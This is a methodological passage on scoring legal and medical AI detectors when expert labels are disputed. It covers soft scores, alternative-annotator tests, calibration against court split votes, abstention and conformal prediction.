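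A third is the wrong comparison, because a false positive can occur only where the gold label is "no". The adjudicator had rejected nearly all the disputed pairs, so they account for 314 of the 565 gold negatives, or 56%. The rates are:

disputed negatives: 45 / 314 = 14.3%

agreed negatives: 21 / 251 = 8.4%

Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of the 66 errors, but about 37 would have fallen on them if the errors had been spread evenly. "Two-thirds of the errors" therefore makes the pattern sound much stronger than it is. The pattern is still probably real, since seven of the nine individual classifiers also had significantly higher false-positive rates on disputed pairs. It also persisted after the researchers accounted for text length and shared words.

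The word "error" is also doubtful here. For every disputed pair, one of the first two readers had said yes, so when the system accepted such a pair, it agreed with one trained reader and disagreed with the other and with the adjudicator. When it accepted one of the 251 agreed negatives, it disagreed with both readers. The higher rate on disputed pairs could therefore mean that those pairs are harder, that the law does not settle them, or that the adjudicator was too strict.

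The system's confidence was a clearer weakness, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.30 on disputed pairs and 0.15 on agreed ones. It had learned to predict the gold labels without learning which rested on a divided vote. False negatives showed the same trend as false positives, but only 25 disputed pairs had a gold label of "yes", too few for a firm conclusion.

To interpret the 45 acceptances, the researchers could give those pairs to a new panel of French lawyers, mixed with disputed pairs that the system rejected. If the panel accepted the 45 more often, the system would have picked up something that lawyers outside the project also recognize, and the gold labels would look like one adjudicator's habit. If the panel accepted both groups equally often, the system's choices among disputed pairs would have no support beyond the original readers' judgments. Neither result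 would show whether the courts had applied the articles, which perhaps only the judges who wrote the decisions know.

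## Scoring the detector and acting on its verdicts

Builders usually report how often a detector's verdicts match the gold labels. When some of those labels are wrong, a less accurate detector can score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose the gold labels for a set of yes-or-no items match the truth 85% of the time:

| Detector | Matches the truth | Matches the gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 85% |
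| Copies the annotators | 85% | 100% |
| Right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the annotators' | 90% | 78% |

The last detector matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

A builder who knew that the labels were 85% accurate, and that the two sets of mistakes were independent, could work backwards to the detector's true accuracy:

(0.78 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.90

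For the detector that copies its annotators, the same formula gives an impossible 121%, because it makes the same mistakes they do. In this example, any score above 85% means the detector agrees with some wrong labels. But in a disputed field, the builder doesn't know how accurate the labels are, so they need other ways to score the detector.

### Separate scores for settled and disputed items

The simplest remedy is to report one score for items on which the experts agreed and another for the rest. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single score misleads. If 60% of experts support the majority answer on each item, another expert from the same pool should match it about 60% of the time, only ten points better than guessing. That expert has almost no chance of matching 80 or more labels out of 100, but the chance rises to 99%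 if 90% of experts support the majority answer.

One study tested this on chest X-rays, using the majority verdict of five radiologists as the gold label. Three other radiologists matched that label about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% when they split three to two. The study also scored the detection of medical devices on a 100-point measure that combines missed findings with false alarms. On the unanimous images, the three radiologists scored 98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 22 points lower. On the images that split the panel, the radiologists scored 72 and the models about 76. A single score across all the images would hide the models' weakness on those with the most reliable labels.

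Scores are also hard to interpret when errors are rare. Suppose most lawyers consider 100 of 10,000 sentences wrong. A lawyer who sides with the majority 90% of the time would flag 90 of those 100 sentences and 990 of the other 9,900, so only 8% of the flags would match the gold labels. A detector's score should therefore be reported with a lawyer's score for comparison.

This method treats the majority verdict as correct. That is usually safe for settled sentences, but on disputed ones the score measures only how often the detector agrees with the majority. Elangovan and colleagues also treat an adjudicator's label as one more opinion, so a disputed item should stay in the disputed group after adjudication.

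### Comparing the detector with each expert

A builder can also test whether the detector agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one annotator at a time. For each item, they compare the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model to the share who agree with the person left out. The model passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does better in this comparison than at least half the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed.

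The same annotators have to label every item, which can leave few items to test on. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged gradable, but could reconstruct the three separate sets of diagnoses for only 78. Those 78 were harder than the others, with more diagnoses per case and lower confidence.

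*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than a set margin, normally 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model.

Both tests assume that whatever the annotators have in common is worth preserving. In 2025, a model that read the rule on void judgments as the Supreme Court later did would have increased disagreement and might have failed them. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running the test within each group. A builder could run it separately for lawyers who put text first and those who put precedent first.

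### Scoring against the share of votes

Instead of choosing one label, a builder can score the detector against the whole vote. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, adapt a common measure, the chance that a detector ranks a positive item above a negative one. If three of five lawyers call a sentence an error, it counts as 0.6 of an error and 0.4 of a correct sentence:

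soft score = Σ p_j (1 − p_i) / (n⁺ n⁻), summed over all pairs in which the detector ranks j above i

Here p is the share of "error" votes for a sentence, n⁺ is the sum of those shares, and n⁻ is the sum of the remaining shares. Suppose three sentences have shares of 1, 0.6 and 0, so that n⁺ is 1.6 and n⁻ is 1.4:

ranked 1, 0.6, 0: (0.4 + 1 + 0.6) / 2.24 = 0.89

ranked 0.6, 1, 0: (0 + 0.6 + 1) / 2.24 = 0.71

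With majority labels, both rankings would score a perfect 1, because the first two sentences would both count as errors. The example also shows that the best possible soft score can be below 1, so a builder should also report the maximum.

When Lionetti and colleagues switched to soft scores on medical images, the best model changed on several tasks. In a test of methods for finding wrong labels, one method fell from second place to near the bottom. Rankings based on soft scores changed less when the researchers resampled the annotations.

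This method rewards a detector for matching professional opinion, but it cannot count two labels as correct for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that assuming one correct rating per item can change which judge model a developer selects. If the lawyers have marked every label they would accept, a builder can instead count the detector's verdict as right when it matches one of those labels.

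### Carrying doubt about the label into the score

A small panel's vote share is an uncertain estimate of opinion across the profession. Suppose three of five randomly chosen lawyers call a sentence an error, and any level of support in the profession seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability that most lawyers would call it an error is 66%. If 30 of 50 lawyers say so, the probability rises to about 92%. A detector that flags the sentence could receive 0.66 points in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

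*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of this kind for images of 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for each image. The researchers used these rankings to draw 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions, scored each classifier against every set, and averaged the results.

In one case, the likeliest diagnoses were a hemangioma, which is usually harmless, and a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier offered three diagnoses but left out melanoma. Its list contained the likeliest condition in 70% of the draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second classifier listed both conditions, and its list contained the likeliest one in nearly every draw. Across the whole test set, a classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between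 draws.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about how expert opinion divides from uncertainty that remains because experts disagree. Adding annotators, such as going from five lawyers to 50, can reduce the first kind. But if 40% of the profession disagrees, hiring more lawyers will only give a more precise estimate of that split.

The result also depends on a model of how annotators make mistakes and on how much the builder trusts those annotators. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels. They warn that if the model of the annotators is wrong, even an unlimited number of annotators may not be enough to find the truth.

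*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's error rates much as Dawid and Skene did, but keeps the resulting probabilities as partial credit instead of turning them into firm labels. The aim is a ranking of AI systems that doesn't change when a few annotators leave. The paper proves that such rankings become stable as the number of items grows, provided that each item has a true level of correctness and the model describes the annotators properly. A stable ranking could still be wrong if most annotators share a mistake.

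### Matching confidence to judges' votes

Courts sometimes publish their own vote shares. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collected the votes in about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the court used in the earlier labelling experiment. The cases contained 17,604 claims that a state had violated a particular article. Judges split on about 7% of these claims, and in roughly 60% of the split seven-judge votes only one judge dissented.

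The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model, on older cases to predict from the facts whether the Court had found a violation. They tested it on 1,463 unanimous and 112 split votes from later cases. On a 100-point scale, it scored 69 on the unanimous votes and 54 on the split ones.

They then compared the model's confidence with its accuracy and with the judges' votes. Confidence matches accuracy if the model is right about 86% of the time when it gives a probability of 86%. Confidence matches the votes if the model gives a violation a probability of about 86% when six of seven judges vote for one. For a yes-or-no question, the distance from the votes is the difference between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who voted for one.

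| Method | Gap between confidence and accuracy, all votes | Distance from the judges, unanimous votes | Distance from the judges, split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.8 | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Training on vote shares | 22.3 | 24.7 | 40.7 |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.3 |

All figures are in percentage points, and lower is better. Training on vote shares made little difference, perhaps because so few votes were split. Temperature scaling divides the total inside the logistic function by a constant, here 5.5, which turns a probability of 95% into 63%. It nearly closed the gap between confidence and accuracy and seemed to bring the model closer to the judges on split votes.

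That second improvement is misleading, because scaling pulls every probability towards 50%, including those for unanimous votes. If 60% of the split votes were six to one and the rest were five to two or four to three, a model that always answered 50% would differ from the judges by 24 to 30 points. The scaled model, at 28.3 points, does no better. Xu and colleagues also conclude that scaling did not really align the model with the judges. A newer model might do better, but a builder should still compare it with a constant answer.

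A single number usually cannot predict both the Court's decision and the split among its judges. If a detector could predict perfectly that the judges would vote four to three to find a violation, it should give 100% as the probability that the Court finds a violation and 57% as the share of judges who vote for one. Users need to know which figure they are reading, and that neither is the probability that the Court was right.

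### When both labels are reasonable

A mismatch with the gold label may not be a mistake. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models decide 15 appeals that had divided real judges. Other models wrote the arguments for each side. To study which arguments persuaded the judge models, Suttle and Lillis classified them by whether they relied on text, purpose, precedent or the wider legal system.

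Two research assistants labelled 50 submissions and agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.42 and 0.49. Suttle chose between their labels to create the gold standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the gold label for 70% of first arguments, 60% of last arguments and 50% of main arguments.

When the researchers reviewed a subset of the model's outputs, they found that in most mismatches the model's label and the gold label were both reasonable. The model missed the gold label for the main argument in 25 of the 50 submissions. If its label was reasonable in 15 of those, counting reasonable labels as correct would raise its score from 50% to 80%.

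The review concerned types of argument, so it does not show that conflicting verdicts on the law are usually both reasonable. A lenient reviewer could also excuse real mistakes. A builder who repeats the check should hide which label came from the model and mix in some deliberately wrong labels. If the reviewing lawyer calls those reasonable too, the lawyer's approval is weak evidence that a label is reasonable.

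### When to flag a sentence

To turn a probability into a decision, the builder has to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose missing an error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and the probability of an error is p:

expected cost of flagging: 1 × (1 − p)

expected cost of not flagging: 10 × p

flag if 10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9%

The rule requires p to be the probability that the sentence is wrong. If the detector learned from vote shares, its output predicts the share of lawyers who would object. In 2025, a detector that correctly predicted that 10% of lawyers would object to "at any time" would have flagged the sentence, and the user would have been glad of the flag. But the same threshold would also flag every correct statement that a tenth of lawyers reject. Flagging those statements is a policy choice that the formula cannot justify.

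The probability must also be reliable for the kind of sentence being checked. Confidence can be less reliable on disputed items, as *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* found, so a threshold that works well on settled law may miss too many errors where the law is disputed.

Asking a lawyer is a third option. If the loss from asking is half that of a false alarm, and the answer always settles the question, asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability of an error is between 5% and 50%. But if lawyers disagree about the question, asking one more may not settle it.

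### What an output of 50% can mean

If a memo gives a filing deadline without naming the court, a detector might reasonably output 50%, though the answer may be obvious once someone adds the court's name. The detector might also output 50% for a sentence about a well-documented question on which lawyers are evenly divided, and then there is no missing fact to look up. The threshold rule would flag both sentences, but the user needs different help with each.

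| Likely cause | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Add the fact and run the detector again | Ask the user for it |
| Experts are split | Compare predictions for individual lawyers or schools | Report both views with reasons |
| The law leaves a choice | Read the provision | Say that either option is permitted |
| The detector has seen little like this | Look for similar training items | Send the sentence to a specialist |

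A detector with a separate output for each lawyer can help distinguish these causes. Five outputs near 0.5 suggest the lawyers would all be unsure. Outputs near 0 for some lawyers and near 1 for others suggest they would give firm but conflicting answers.

Sometimes the input doesn't contain the information needed to settle a case. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that image classifiers consistently got wrong. Dermatologists' agreement with the recorded labels was also lower on these images, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.61 on ordinary images, and image quality explained part of the difficulty. For a blurred image, a better photograph would be more useful than another expert's vote.

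### Abstaining, reporting both views and asking a person

A detector can abstain when its probability falls in a middle range. The builder should publish how often it abstains alongside its accuracy on the remaining sentences, because a detector can look accurate by abstaining on every hard one. The interface should show each abstention, or users may assume that an unflagged sentence is correct. Abstaining would not have helped with void judgments if the detector had confidently followed the consensus.

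Language-model judges can also be unstable in ways that a single run doesn't reveal. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, the judge models changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. A builder can run the judge on each disputed sentence with the sides in both orders and abstain if the verdict changes.

A more informative response is to return every label that remains plausible. Conformal prediction does this, using labelled examples to determine how large the sets of labels must be to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The result depends on how those examples are labelled. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) reports that when the examples were labelled by majority vote, the sets contained experts' diagnoses about 10% less often than the intended 72%. Sampling labels in proportion to the experts' opinions closed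 the gap. For a memo, a set containing both "error" and "no error" shows only that the detector could not rule out either, so the user still needs reasons.

In 2025, a useful note on the void-judgment sentence would have been: "Most federal appeals courts accept this, but the rule requires a reasonable time and makes no exception for void judgments. Consider advising the client to act promptly." A lawyer could have acted on that note without knowing how the Supreme Court would rule. The detector's builder would need to check that the reasons in the note are accurate, which is easier than settling the dispute because anyone can compare them with the rule and the cases.

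Some sentences still need a decision, and who should make it depends on the question. A partner can decide how cautious the firm should be, but a specialist in federal procedure can better judge what the rule means. Whoever decides should see both sets of reasons, and the builder should record who decided, when and why. If the builder later uses the decision as training data, they should not treat it as a label that everyone agreed on.

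### A shortlist that tolerates disputed labels

A detector can also be useful without giving a firm verdict on each item. A lawyer who wants examples of how French courts apply an article without citing it can start from a ranked list of passages and judge each one. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* built such a list without using the experts' labels, by combining the verdicts of four language models with measures of how closely each passage matched the article.

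Of the top 200 pairs, 151 had a positive gold label, a precision of 76%. A random selection would have had about 89. Among the top 100, 77 were positive, and the first two readers had disagreed on 15 of the other 23. So 92 of the 100 had been accepted by at least one of those readers, compared with 75% of pairs in the whole dataset. For someone looking for examples, a borderline passage takes a minute to read and may be interesting.

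The precision would probably be lower on ordinary court decisions, because the dataset contained only pairs that OpenAI's o3 had already accepted. The top 200 contained only a third of the positive pairs, so a scholar could not use the list to count how often courts apply an article. The count would also depend on whose standard decided the close cases.
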